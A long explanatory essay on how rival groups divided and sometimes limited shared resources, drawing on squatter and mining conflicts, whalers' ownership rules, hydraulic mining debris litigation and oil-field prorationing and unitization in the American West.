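Going to court did not always settle the matter either. In Santa Cruz County, a landowner sued squatters who had cut his hay and built houses in his meadow, and found that every juror belonged to the Squatters' League. In 1861, squatters on the Chabolla grant near San Jose refused to leave even though the Supreme Court had already confirmed the owner's title. They had a cannon, and the sheriff's posse deserted him.

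Once an owner won his case, a squatter who left quietly lost everything he had built. Clay argues that some squatters used violence at this point to make their threats credible and get the owner to pay them to leave. One squatter, John Balkwill, offered to leave for $1,200, and the shooting started only after the other side refused. But serious injuries and deaths were rare in these disputes. Clay attributes this to the state government, which punished crimes by owners and squatters alike and made owners go through the courts to evict anyone.

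The worst clash took place in a city, Sacramento, which Clay's data leave out. The city stood on land that Sutter claimed under a Mexican grant of 1841, and he and his agents had sold lots there to merchants and speculators. Squatters argued that the grant was invalid or did not cover the city, so the lots were public land open to settlers. They formed an association and issued their own titles. In August 1850, after a county court had ruled against one of them, about forty armed squatters marched through the streets, and a crowd led by the mayor, Hardin Bigelow, confronted them. The gunfire killed the city assessor and the squatters' leader, James Maloney, and badly wounded Bigelow. The next day the sheriff died trying to arrest squatters outside the city.

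Lots in a boom town were valuable and hard to replace, so this case also fits the prediction. But the squatters had occupied lots for months without a battle, and the lots did not suddenly become more valuable in August. Their situation changed when a court ruled against them and officials started to evict them. Many local people sympathised with the squatters. One of their leaders, Charles Robinson, won election to the state legislature while facing charges over the riot.

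Iowa's claim clubs had avoided this sort of fight by controlling the auction before any rival owned the land. Sacramento's squatters could not do this, because their rivals had bought the lots from someone who already claimed to own them.

### Hired gunmen in Wyoming

In Wyoming, a group of rich cattlemen turned to private force after they began to lose control of the rules. Ranchers grazed their herds on public land. At first, a rancher who found someone else's cattle in a valley looked elsewhere, but as grass grew scarcer, owners formed associations to run the roundups and hired detectives to catch thieves. In 1884 the territory put the largest, the Wyoming Stock Growers Association, in charge of the official roundups and of selling any unbranded calves found in them, which smaller ranchers thought was a way to rob them.

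The big ranchers accused their smaller neighbours of stealing cattle, especially in Johnson County, in the north of the state. Some of them probably were stealing, but local juries seldom convicted anyone. In April 1892 the big ranchers sent about fifty armed men north by train with a list of men to kill. Roughly half of them were gunmen hired in Texas. They surrounded a cabin and killed Nick Ray and Nate Champion, but Champion held them off alone for most of a day. This gave some 200 local men time to gather and besiege the invaders at a ranch. President Benjamin Harrison sent in the cavalry, which took the invaders into custody. No court ever convicted them, partly because Johnson County couldn't afford to keep the case going.

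One of Anderson and Hill's main claims is that there is no record of hired gunmen banding together to trample on everyone else's property. This episode doesn't contradict that claim if one reads it narrowly, because the Wyoming gunmen's employers organised them. But an association that ranchers had formed to protect property ended up supplying the leaders and money for an armed invasion.

The prediction fits this case less well. Cattle had been a poor business since the terrible winter of 1886–87, so the prize had probably not grown. The invaders seem to have attacked because they expected an easy fight against scattered men in cabins and had given up on winning in court. The fight was harder than they expected, and only the cavalry saved them from a much worse defeat.

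### Lawsuits over rivers and veins

The companies that diverted rivers from their beds, and those that mined the richest lodes, fought mainly in court, which suggests that a valuable prize was not enough to cause violence.

River companies sued one another so often partly because larger sums were at stake. Their projects could also last for years and bring a company into conflict with other companies and every miner working on the banks. Miners could not settle these disputes by agreeing that whoever was there first should stay, because a dam damaged ground its builders had never set foot on.

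The earlier game left out lawsuits. Suppose again that two sides are evenly matched and the loser of a fight loses 30, and that a lawsuit costs each side 4 whoever wins.

| Value of the ground | Expected gain from a fight | Expected gain from a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | +1 |
| 40 | +5 | +16 |
| 400 | +185 | +196 |

Suing is better than fighting by 11, whatever the ground is worth. Richer ground makes a challenger more likely to dispute a claim, but not more likely to use a gun. Whether he does depends on what a lawsuit costs compared with a fight, and on his chances in each. If he has only a 1 in 10 chance in court, then on ground worth 40 he expects to gain nothing by suing and 5 by fighting, so he fights. Squatters facing a judge who had already ruled against them, and Wyoming ranchers facing a hostile jury, were in something like this position. A company with good lawyers and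 a dam that gunmen could wreck had more reason to sue.

In lode mines, a vein of gold or silver runs down into the rock at an angle, so miners' rules generally let whoever owned the top of a vein follow it down, even under a neighbour's land. This worked only if everyone agreed on where one vein ended and another began. On the Comstock Lode, a very rich body of silver and gold found in Nevada in 1859, the ore reached the surface in several parallel strips, and the companies that had claimed different strips argued over whether these were separate veins or branches of a single one. Whoever won would own ore worth millions of dollars.

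The Comstock companies hired geologists to testify for them and were repeatedly accused of bribing witnesses, jurors and judges. In August 1864 all three judges of Nevada's territorial supreme court resigned under public pressure. By the end of 1865, according to a later federal history of the Comstock, litigation had cost the companies about $10 million, around a fifth of everything the mines had produced. Elsewhere, in Aurora and Bodie, McGrath found professional gunmen on mining company payrolls, and a few of the killings there were over mining property.

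## Did the rules protect outsiders or the resource itself?

Nearly all the rules that miners and squatters made for themselves settled who could have a particular piece of ground. Rules like these divide a resource among rivals. Other rules limit a total, such as how much the whole group takes or how much damage it does to other people in the process. A group can be very good at dividing a resource without setting any limits of this kind.

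Some rules that look like limits on mining only divided the ground among the miners. Jackass Gulch capped a claim at 100 feet square, but the next man took the next 100 feet, so together the miners could still dig up the whole gulch. At Mormon Island, a company owed damages if its dam flooded an existing claim, but this rule protected only other miners. Miners at Mount Kare came closer to limiting the mining itself when they made people give up their motorised pumps, though they seem to have done so to keep the shares equal.

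Whaling is a better place than gold mining to look for a limit on the total taken, because whales breed. Gold runs out however carefully people dig it, but whalers could have carried on indefinitely if they had killed no more whales than the herds could replace.

### Who owned a harpooned whale

In the mid-nineteenth century, a single whale could be worth $2,000 to $3,000, several times an average American family's yearly income. Rival ships often chased the same animal. A whale might break free of one crew and die beside another, or a carcass might drift away in a storm, and there was no court at sea to decide who owned it.

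In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) pieced together the whalers' rules from court reports, seamen's journals and Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick*. He found several rules, which varied from one whaling ground to another.

| Rule | Where | Who owned the whale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast fish, loose fish | British ships off Greenland | The crew whose line held it. If the line came loose, anyone could take it |
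| Iron holds the whale | American ships, especially those hunting sperm whales | The crew whose harpoon first stayed in it, as long as they kept up the chase and claimed it before another ship began cutting it up |
| Halves | Around the Galápagos Islands | The first harpooner and the ship that finally took it, equally |
| Finder's reward | Cape Cod | The crew that killed it, minus a small payment to whoever found it on the beach |

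The Greenland rule could be harsh. If a ship was towing a dead whale and the line snapped in a storm, another ship could take the carcass. Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* describes an 1820 book in which William Scoresby, a whaling captain from Whitby in England, defended the rule. Scoresby thought that if the first crew kept its right to a loose whale, other captains would leave it alone for fear of a lawsuit, and nobody would get it.

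Ellickson thinks this rule suited Greenland because the whales there were slow and fairly docile, so a line usually held. Sperm whales swam faster, dived deeper and fought harder, and a crew often had to cut its line to save the boat. Some crews tied the harpoon line to a drogue, a wooden float that tired the whale and marked where it was. Under the Greenland rule these crews would have owned nothing. Sperm whales also swam in schools, so it was worth harpooning as many as possible before stopping to secure any.

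He concluded that whalers had chosen rules that maximised their joint wealth, meaning rules that kept down the combined losses from settling disputes and from useful work left undone because nobody had a good reason to do it. Whalers didn't award a whale to whoever held the carcass, which would have led ships to wait for others to do the dangerous part. They also didn't award it to whichever ship had a "reasonable prospect" of catching it, because captains would have argued endlessly about what was reasonable.

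Ellickson expects such rules only in close-knit groups, whose members deal with one another repeatedly and can find out about bad behaviour and punish it. Whalers worked all over the world, but many knew each other. By 1812, 149 men from the small island of Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships. When two whaling ships met at sea, the officers often visited each other for hours to trade news, letters and supplies.

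Ellickson admits that an explanation devised after the fact can be too neat. If his theory is right, whalers might have done better with one rule for sperm whales and another for right whales, but they varied their rules by place instead.

### Were there really settled rules?

Robert Deal, a historian who read logbooks and the testimony behind some of the court cases, thinks Ellickson trusted the judges too much. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011), he argues that whalers had only general maxims, which even experienced captains often understood poorly. Whalers settled most disputes by compromise, based on what seemed honourable at the time, and judges then described these habits as established customs.

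Scoresby's logbook for 1812 supports Deal. That July, as captain of the *Resolution*, Scoresby sent his boats to help another ship, the *John*, with a whale it had harpooned. The *John*'s harpoon came out, and the *Resolution* caught the whale. Under the Greenland rule the whale belonged to the *Resolution*, and the crew insisted on their claim. This was difficult for Scoresby because his father was captain of the *John*. He agreed that the crew had the legal right, but thought that "by the laws of honour" the whale should go to the *John*, which had wounded it first. The crew replied that the *John* had fallen too far behind to catch it. Whether the first ship could still catch the whale was irrelevant under the Greenland rule, but it mattered a great deal under the American one.

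Deal found even less agreement in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, where all five of the reported American court cases over whales at sea began. In one of them, *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, he could find no rule in the testimony of the crews and expert witnesses. In another, *Swift v. Gifford* (1872), both sides had agreed in writing that New England whalers always gave a whale to the ship whose harpoon first stayed in it, and legal scholars took this as proof of a settled custom. Ellickson also doubted that the custom was that universal, so he and Deal are closer on this case than Deal's criticism suggests.

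A more serious objection concerns Ellickson's claim that whalers matched their rules to the whales they hunted. *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* argues that Americans were already using the iron rule for bowhead and right whales in the North Atlantic, and kept it when they moved on to sperm whales. If so, they did not devise it for sperm whales, the harder prey, and Ellickson loses one of his best examples. He could still say that the rule suited the drogue, which some early New Englanders had copied from Native Americans.

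Neither disputes that whalers rarely fought or sued over whales. Angela Fernandez, who reviewed Deal's book for Jotwell in 2017, explains that captains had good reason to get along. A captain trapped in ice might need his rival to rescue him, and when whales were plentiful it was usually better to split a disputed whale and look for another. On Deal's account, vague standards kept the peace as well as clear rules could have. Other groups of rivals may not need to agree on precise rules either, if they meet often and depend on one another.

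### Whale hunting in a laboratory

In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012), Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues tested Ellickson's idea on 144 students, who hunted circles on a computer screen. The instructions never mentioned whales. Each student steered a stick figure, could see only part of the hunting area and threw lines at circles that came within range. A whole circle was usually worth a dollar. If two students caught the same one, each got a quarter of its value and the rest was lost. The students had to work out for themselves who owned what. They played thirteen rounds in pairs and then thirteen or more in groups of six, with a chat room open between rounds.

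Students could buy ordinary lines for 10 cents or coloured ones for 20 cents. A coloured line marked a circle as the thrower's even if the circle escaped. The mark was worth paying for only if others respected it, as under the iron rule, so the researchers could partly infer from the purchases which rule each student was following. In the "right whale" version, where the researchers expected the Greenland rule, the first throw at a circle succeeded three times in four. In the "sperm whale" version, where they expected the iron rule, the circles moved 50 per cent faster and the first throw succeeded one time in four.

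A throw counted as wasteful if somebody else already had a line on the circle. Three of the six groups hunting right whales agreed in the chat on something like the Greenland rule ("first tagged first served", as one student put it), and by the end they averaged 1.8 wasteful throws a round. The other three averaged 8.0. The sperm whale groups averaged 4.3, after an adjustment for the extra throws that harder prey required. All six sperm whale groups used the Greenland rule more than the iron rule, the opposite of the prediction.

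The researchers suspected that the participants mattered as much as the type of whale. For the second half of the experiment they recruited students twelve at a time and ranked the pairs by how often they threw at circles that were already on a line. Without telling the students, they put the three best-behaved pairs in one group of six and the three worst in another. Over the last six rounds with right whales, the "civil" groups made an average of 9.3 wasteful throws and the "rude" groups 29.3. With only six groups of each kind, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). In five of the six civil groups, more than 80 per cent of the throws that were not wasteful fitted the Greenland rule.

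Then the prey changed to sperm whales without warning. Wasteful throws began to rise again in three of the civil groups. The groups did not adopt the iron rule, though thirteen rounds may have been too few for that.

The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that strangers can invent a rule for dividing a resource without any authority, if enough of them are inclined to respect one another. Real whaling may have selected for such people, since a captain who kept ignoring the rules would have had trouble staying in business. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that people find the particular rule that suits their prey. Wilson and colleagues also wanted to study how people divide a resource, not whether they overuse it, so they made all the circles reappear every round, and the students could not deplete them however much they hunted.

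### No limit on the number killed

Whalers emptied one ground after another and had to sail farther for each cargo. Yet, as Ellickson acknowledges, they set no quotas and made no rule to protect young whales or females.

The whalers' rules probably sped up the killing. Deal (2010) points out in *Laws of Honour* that a captain who knew a whale belonged to someone else stopped arguing and went to find another. Suppose a hypothetical whaling ground has 1,000 whales, and the herd would grow by 50 a year if nobody hunted it. If 20 ships work there and each kills three whales a year, the herd shrinks.

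| | Whales per ship per year | Total killed | Change in the herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships waste time on quarrels | 3 | 60 | −10 |
| Ships agree who owns each whale | 4 | 80 | −30 |
| Ships agree on ownership and on a limit | 2.5 | 50 | 0 |

An ownership rule gives every captain a third more whales immediately, so all of them would want it. Captains would be harder to persuade to accept the limit. Suppose a whale is worth $2,000 dead, but would add $3,000 to the value of future catches if left alive. If each of the 20 captains spares one whale, each gives up $2,000 and gains $3,000. But a captain who spares one on his own gains only a twentieth of the $3,000, or $150, and the next ship may well kill the whale anyway. Around 1846 the world's whaling fleet had more than 930 ships, which would have cut his share to about $3.

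Rules protecting the whales were also harder to enforce. When one captain took another's whale, the victim knew and could complain in every port. But killing a calf a thousand miles from land wronged no particular person, and probably nobody outside the crew knew.

Ellickson offers two explanations of his own. The first is that whalers could not have run a quota system, because they would have needed to understand well how whales breed and to monitor catches around the world. This is convincing for quotas but less so for a rule against killing calves, which would have been hard to enforce but would not have required counting the world's whales. The second is that New Englanders may have done best by taking the whales quickly, before competitors from Japan or the American South could get them. In that case the rules helped the whalers of the time but harmed everyone who might have hunted whales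 later.

The legal scholar R. Brent Walton argued in 1999 that an industry that destroys its own supply has committed suicide, whatever it earned in the meantime. In *The Law of the Whale Hunt*, Deal agrees that Ellickson has no good answer to this, and doubts that anyone can know whether whalers' practices maximised their profits. But he thinks it is misleading to say that whalers knowingly destroyed a shared resource.

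Before about 1850, most American whalers did not believe they could run out of whales. In 1834 a retired captain wrote to a Nantucket newspaper that sperm whales in the Pacific numbered in the millions and that a fleet of 700 ships could never wipe them out. He thought more than a thousand whales died naturally for every one that whalers killed. When whales became hard to find, people generally assumed the whales had moved. By the time whalers accepted that stocks were falling, they faced competition from oil made from coal. Articles in 1856 and 1857 reported that one Kentucky plant with thirty workers could make 20,000 barrels a year. At that rate, about a dozen plants could match the output of the whole American whaling fleet, which employed about 15,000 men. Petroleum then replaced both whale oil and coal oil, and Deal concludes that by this point whalers had no reason to conserve whales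 for an industry that would soon be obsolete.

Whaling is therefore an imperfect test of whether rivals will limit their total catch, since people are unlikely to restrain themselves over a danger they don't believe in. But it was also convenient for whalers not to believe in it. Writers had warned since the eighteenth century that whalers might hunt too many whales, and especially that killing the young was destructive. Even a captain who took these warnings seriously had little to gain by acting on them if his rivals didn't.

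### Hillsides washed into the rivers

Miners in California could not claim ignorance of the effects of their work. From the 1850s, some of them turned from digging to hydraulic mining, which washed away whole hillsides with jets of water. Lorenzo Sawyer's opinion in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.* (1884) describes the method. Miners first blasted hard ground, sometimes with 15 to 20 tons of powder at once, and then aimed a water cannon at it. The water carried the earth through sluices that caught the gold, and the rest went into the nearest stream. The nozzles were no more than an inch across in 1855 and four to nine inches by the 1880s. One eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine fired 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour. Several cannon often ran through the night under electric lights.

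By then the mines along the Yuba River had washed out more than 100 million cubic yards of earth, and engineers thought another 700 million remained. In places the debris had filled mountain streams to a depth of 150 feet. In the valley, the bed of the Yuba had risen above its own banks. Sand and gravel had buried every riverside farm in an area twelve miles long and two miles wide. Marysville survived behind levees, which its people had to raise every year and pay for through a special tax. When one broke, the water stood several feet deep in the business district.

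The miners' rules were of little use to the farmers. A mining district might cover only a few square miles, but the debris had filled the rivers for 75 miles or more. If a neighbour flooded a miner's claim, the miner could call a meeting, refuse to help the neighbour in the next dispute or flood him back. A farmer in the valley had no vote and nothing the miners needed. Earlier miners had driven out foreigners and Indians who could not punish them for it. The hydraulic companies had no quarrel with the farmers, but they too could leave outsiders to suffer the damage.

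In theory, the farmers could have paid the miners to stop. In a 1960 article, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, a rancher and a farmer will reach the most productive arrangement no matter which of them is legally responsible for damage by the cattle. Suppose a mining company earns $50,000 a year from its water cannon and does $200 of damage a year to each of 400 farms, or $80,000 in total. If each farmer paid $162.50 a year, they could offer the company $65,000 to stop, and everyone would be better off. But each farmer would do even better if the other 399 paid the full amount. The real farmers also faced several companies and many smaller sources of debris, and any of these might have held out for more money.

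Farmers in the area went to court instead. In 1882 Edwards Woodruff, whom the National Archives describe as a wheat farmer, sued the North Bloomfield company and several others on their behalf. He owned a block of buildings in Marysville and two farms on the Feather River, where debris had completely buried 125 acres.

On 7 January 1884 the federal circuit court ruled for him. Sawyer rejected the argument that Congress and California had authorised the dumping by recognising and regulating mining. He also found that the companies had not acquired a right to dump by doing it for years, because people in the valley had objected throughout. The companies could not rely on the "customs of miners" either, because the law recognised only local customs, and any custom that allowed miners to damage other people's land in this way would be illegal and void.

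Sawyer also refused to weigh the cost to the companies, since Woodruff's rights were clear. Deady, in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co*, agreed with the ruling but wrote that he was far from indifferent to its effect on the large capital invested in the mines. The court banned dumping debris, but Malakoff Diggins State Park's *Sawyer Decision* notes that miners could still use water cannon if they kept the waste out of the rivers. Doing so was expensive, and Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011) describes the ruling as in effect shutting down the industry. The North Bloomfield company kept releasing debris into a creek after the ruling, and the court fined it $1,500 for contempt.

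## Have rival extractors ever agreed to slow down together?

Some oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma agreed to slow down in the 1920s and 1930s, but most could not do it until a government forced them to. In the largest field, even soldiers slowed the pumping only temporarily. Oil companies had more reason to hold back than whalers or California's hydraulic miners, because pumping too fast damaged their own field. A whaler who spared a whale mostly left it for other captains, and debris from the mines buried other people's land.

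### Why neighbours raced to drain one reservoir

American landowners generally own the minerals under their land, but oil can move underground. It usually lies between natural gas above and water below. Pressure from the gas and water, and from gas dissolved in the oil, pushes oil up any well drilled into the reservoir. Pressure then falls around the well, and more oil flows towards it, some of it from under the neighbours' land.

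Under the rule of capture, courts held that oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, without trying to work out whose it had been, much as a loose whale off Greenland belonged to whoever caught it. A company that waited could lose its oil to a neighboring company. Landowners added to the hurry by granting short leases that lapsed unless the company soon produced something.

Fast pumping also leaves oil in the ground. As the pressure drops, gas escapes from the oil, as it does from an opened bottle of soda. The remaining oil is thicker and sticks in the pores of the rock, and companies have to pay for pumps to lift the part that still moves. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites a federal board's estimate from the 1920s that competing companies recovered only 20 to 25 per cent of a field's oil, while careful withdrawal could recover 85 to 90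 per cent. The second figure was probably far too high. In 1957, a trade journal expected 44 per cent from fields under a single manager and 39 per cent from fields split among several. Even that five-point difference was worth more than $15 million on a field of 100 million barrels.

Ten companies hold equal parts of a hypothetical oil field. Oil sells for $1 a barrel and a well costs $25,000. Ten wells would recover 6 million barrels, but each extra well lowers the total by the same amount, so 80 wells would recover only 3 million. Each company's share of the oil equals its share of the wells.

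| | The other nine drill 1 well each | The other nine drill 8 wells each |
|---|---|---|
| Company drills 1 well | $575,000 | $20,000 |
| Company drills 8 wells | $2,480,000 | $100,000 |

A company earns more with eight wells than with one, whatever the others do. So all ten drill eight and earn $100,000 apiece, when they could have earned $575,000 apiece if each had drilled one. The companies on the Hendrick field in west Texas did much the same. They drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 a well, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly.

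A company's size changes this calculation. In the example, the field loses about 43,000 barrels for each extra well. A company with half the wells loses about half of that, but a company with a hundredth of them loses only about 430 barrels. Small companies also had more to gain from draining their neighbours, since they had little oil of their own. Libecap and Wiggins therefore expected large companies to want limits and small ones to resist them.

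### Six companies at Yates, a thousand in East Texas

Oil companies could end the race to pump by buying one another out, but this happened in few fields. They could also form a unit, in which one company runs the whole field and everyone shares the profit. By 1947 only 12 of about 3,000 American fields were complete units. The most common remedy was prorationing, which let each company keep its own wells but gave it a quota of the field's output.

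Libecap and Wiggins compared five large fields that companies developed between 1926 and 1935. They measured how concentrated ownership was by squaring each company's share of a field's wells, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. At Yates, in west Texas, one company owned 12 of the first 17 wells and five others owned one each. The squares add up to about 0.52, so ownership was as concentrated as if 1.9 equal companies had shared the field.

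| Field | Equivalent number of equal companies | Private agreement on output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | Within two months | Companies complied without the state |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within a month | Worked at first, then needed the state |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | None | Worked under state quotas |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | None | Worked under state quotas |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | State quotas failed without troops or federal help |

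The Yates companies first set a quota for each well, which soon led them to drill too many. Within months they closed the loophole by switching to quotas based on acreage. They hired an umpire to check output and settle disputes. The field produced less than 150,000 barrels a day, though its wells might have produced 4 million running wide open.

At Oklahoma City, one company held two-thirds of the land when bargaining began, and wells cost $155,000 each, a strong reason to drill fewer. Then explorers followed the oil under the city, where the plots were tiny. Fifty-seven more companies arrived in just over two years, 45 of them with fewer than five wells. The private limits broke down, and the larger companies asked Oklahoma to set quotas. This change within a single field is better evidence than the comparison between fields, which could differ in many ways. Libecap and Wiggins checked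 two of these differences, drilling cost and field size, and neither predicted which companies reached agreement.

The small companies behaved as the theory predicted. Published reports named 16 companies that broke or challenged Oklahoma City's quotas between 1930 and 1932, and all of them were small. The large companies pumped millions of barrels less than their quotas allowed.

At Seminole, 16 of 20 companies at a meeting in May 1927 voted to restrain drilling. They owned 73 per cent of the wells, but two months later every company was pumping at full capacity. A majority at a miners' meeting could bind a whole district because miners who ignored its decisions lost their neighbours' protection. An oil company could ignore a vote without needing that protection, because it legally owned whatever it pumped.

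### The East Texas crisis

On 3 October 1930, the prospector C. M. Joiner struck oil on a farm in East Texas. The field was 43 miles long, the largest yet found. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*, Humble, a large oil company, offered to build the first pipeline and buy from everyone if the operators accepted 20-acre units, but they refused. By early 1933, more than 1,000 companies had drilled about 10,000 wells.

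The oil reached the market during the Depression. Reports of the lowest price in 1931 range from 2 to 10 cents a barrel, while a barrel cost about 80 cents to produce. Operators kept pumping because they had already paid for their wells, and any oil they left in the ground would go to somebody else.

The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, ordered a limit of 90,000 barrels a day in April 1931. Leaders of the small operators got a court to block the order. That summer a federal court ruled that the commission could act against physical waste, such as lost pressure, but could not limit output to hold up prices. Governor Ross Sterling proposed a voluntary limit of 200,000 barrels a day, but almost nobody took it seriously. William Farish of Humble Oil said that no one in the industry "has sense enough or knows enough" to regulate it.

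In August, 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Sterling for martial law. He declared the oil counties in a state of insurrection and sent 1,100 soldiers, who shut every well. Time's *East Texas Prorated* reported that the wells reopened after 19 days, with a limit of 225 barrels a day each. The price jumped from 2 cents to 85 cents almost overnight.

The limit applied to each well, so companies drilled more wells. Over the next year and a half they drilled an average of 110 a week, and the commission kept cutting the allowance to hold down total output. By December 1932 the allowance was 37 barrels a well. State law guaranteed 40 barrels to wells that needed pumps, so companies spent $3,500 a well fitting pumps to wells that flowed without them. A congressional committee later reported that the quota rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells, which at $26,000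 each would have cost nearly $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field.

Some producers sued, and in October 1931 a federal judge blocked the commission's quotas again. Sterling had his commanding general impose them instead, and cut the allowance further. In December 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Sterling v. Constantin* that he had no right to do this. The lower court had found that there had never been a riot or uprising in the field. Meanwhile, other injunctions had blocked all 19 orders the commission issued in 1932.

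By then many small operators had changed their minds, because falling pressure and low prices were ruining them too. In June 1932, 90 per cent of East Texas operators asked for quotas again. In November the legislature let the commission match output to market demand, and the price recovered from 10 cents to 85.

But a minority could still undo this. Some operators sold "hot oil", pumped above their quotas, while others won new injunctions. Many state inspectors took bribes, and operators met other inspectors with shotguns. Humble and Gulf refused to buy hot oil and paid more to operators who kept to their quotas, but other buyers bought the oil they turned down. In March 1933 saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times. In May the field's output peaked at more than a million barrels a day, and the price fell to 4 cents a barrel.

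The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 then let the federal government ban hot oil from interstate trade. Libecap and Wiggins count this as the first effective control apart from the army's, but in late 1934 Time's *Boiling Oil* reported that at least 100,000 barrels a day of hot oil were still flowing. It also described a new federal board in Kilgore, which let oil leave Texas only with a certificate that it was legal. The state's enforcement officer, who knew the smugglers by sight, approved about one application in seven.

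The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 1935, and Congress replaced it with the Connally Act on 22 February. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Interstate Transportation of Petroleum Products*, forbids anyone to ship oil out of a state if it was produced in breach of that state's own limits, but sets no quota itself. It also lets the president require a certificate for each shipment. According to Jasinski (2010), in *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935*, violators faced a fine of up to $2,000 and six months in prison. Congress had meant the law to expire in 1937 but made it permanent. Producers now had to go to officials before they could sell oil outside Texas, so officials no longer had to look for violators among 10,000 wells.

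### What each company knew about its own wells

Quotas slowed the pumping but left companies with a reason to drill too many wells. A unit would also have removed that reason, because one manager would place the wells wherever they worked best. To form one, the companies had to agree on permanent shares of the profit, because after a manager had closed some wells and used others to inject water, nobody could tell whose land a barrel had come from.

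Suppose a field is worth $10 million if companies pump it separately and $15 million if they run it as a single unit. The published well data suggest that one company's land holds a tenth of the oil, so the others offer it a tenth of the unit, or $1.5 million. But its engineers have private records suggesting that it would get 16 per cent of the oil by pumping separately, worth $1.6 million, so it refuses. A company whose private records are worse than the published data will sign at once. The others could offer more to a company that refuses, but they cannot check its claim, and every company has a reason to say that its land is better than it looks.

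Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, found that disputes like this repeatedly stalled talks. On the Prentice field in west Texas, companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay a unit for nine years. Small companies with good wells were most likely to hold out, whereas a large company could expect to offset a loss on one lease with gains on others. Agreement became easier as a field emptied and the estimates converged, but by then companies had already wasted much of what a unit could have saved.

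Companies that could not agree to run an oil field as one unit sometimes split it into several. The Slaughter field in west Texas ended up with 28 units, and the companies drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to inject water and keep oil from crossing. These wells produced no oil and cost about $156 million.

State laws made a large difference to how often companies formed units that covered a whole field.

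| Share of output from field-wide units | 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 58% | 64% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Texas | 0% | 7% | 20% |

In Texas, companies could run an oil field as a single unit only if all of them consented. Oklahoma passed a law in 1945 that forced the remaining companies to join once 85 per cent had agreed, and lowered the threshold to 63 per cent in 1951. But both states allowed units only on fields that companies had already developed, and by then each company knew what it stood to lose.

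Most of Wyoming's oil was on federal land, where companies usually formed a unit before anyone had found oil. Nobody yet knew whose land was best, so they could divide the returns by acreage. This resembles the veil of ignorance that McDowell saw in the mining codes, except that the oil companies really didn't know who would benefit. Companies also had good reasons to join, because the government extended the leases of those in a unit and exempted them from its limit on how much land one company could lease. The government collected royalties as the landowner, so it gained when a field produced more.

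Wyoming differed from Texas in other ways, including having fewer small companies. Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for the size of fields and how depleted they were, and still found a gap of nearly 60 percentage points. With only three states, that calculation cannot separate the law's effect from that of Wyoming's other peculiarities. The older federal fields are stronger evidence. Where companies had developed a field before trying to form a unit, they quarrelled just as they did in Texas, even with the same inducements. Companies discovered Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, in 1917 but did not form a unit there until 1939.

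Refusing to join a unit was not always short-sighted. Mohan and Goorha argue in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* that a unit may sometimes be worth less than competition, because unit contracts cannot cover every eventuality. Libecap and Wiggins also blame the weakness of Texas law on the political influence of small companies. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* accepts this as part of the explanation but adds differences in how people held land in Texas and Oklahoma.

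### What it took to hold a limit

One reading of the oil record is that rivals can hold down their total output only if they are few, can measure what each of them takes, and have a state's backing. In the five fields Libecap and Wiggins studied, private agreements worked only with the equivalent of about five equal companies or fewer, and state quotas worked with roughly ten to twelve. Beyond that, Texas needed troops to limit output. Five fields are too few to fix these thresholds, but limiting output clearly took more state force as the number of companies grew.

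A small number of companies could partly make up for a lack of government enforcement, and the reverse was also true. The six Yates companies kept their agreement without the state's help, and East Texas, with more than a thousand companies, came under control once federal officials were checking shipments. But the Yates companies managed alone for less than a year. In 1928 they asked Texas to enforce their agreement because they feared prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire to restrict trade. Texas based half of each company's quota on its number of wells, as the field's one dissenting small company would have preferred, so the companies promptly drilled 51 more at a cost of $750,000.

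Rival oil companies found it hard to limit production together without reliable measurement. They agreed on quotas more often than on units, in which a field is run as a single operation, partly because counting barrels is easier than agreeing on how much oil is still underground. In East Texas, the counting failed when inspectors took bribes, and control returned when officials began checking oil leaving the state.

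The limits helped the fields last. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields, half of them discovered before states regulated output. After 15 years, the older fields were producing 8.6 per cent of their peak output and the newer ones 73.9 per cent. Some of this difference exists only because quotas lowered the newer fields' peaks, which made their later output a larger share of the peak. Still, engineers had good physical reasons to expect slower pumping to recover more oil.

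### Conservation or cartel?

Slower pumping also raised the price of oil, and many people thought this was its real purpose. Small operators called the big companies pirates, and some described what the soldiers enforced as "organized thievery", according to The Texas Observer's *Background of the Oil Majors’ Texas Power* (1959). They had reason to be suspicious. Sterling had once been president of Humble, and the general he put in charge, Jacob Wolters, worked for the Texas Company, later Texaco. *Martial Law*, a wire report from August 1931, said the cuts were expected to push oil to a dollar a barrel or more. In Oklahoma, Governor William Murray sent troops into two fields and announced that they would stay until the price reached a dollar.

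Sterling and Wolters testified that they had limited output to prevent violence, not to affect prices, but the court found no evidence to support their fears. The producers who sued had alleged a conspiracy over prices, but the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether there was one.

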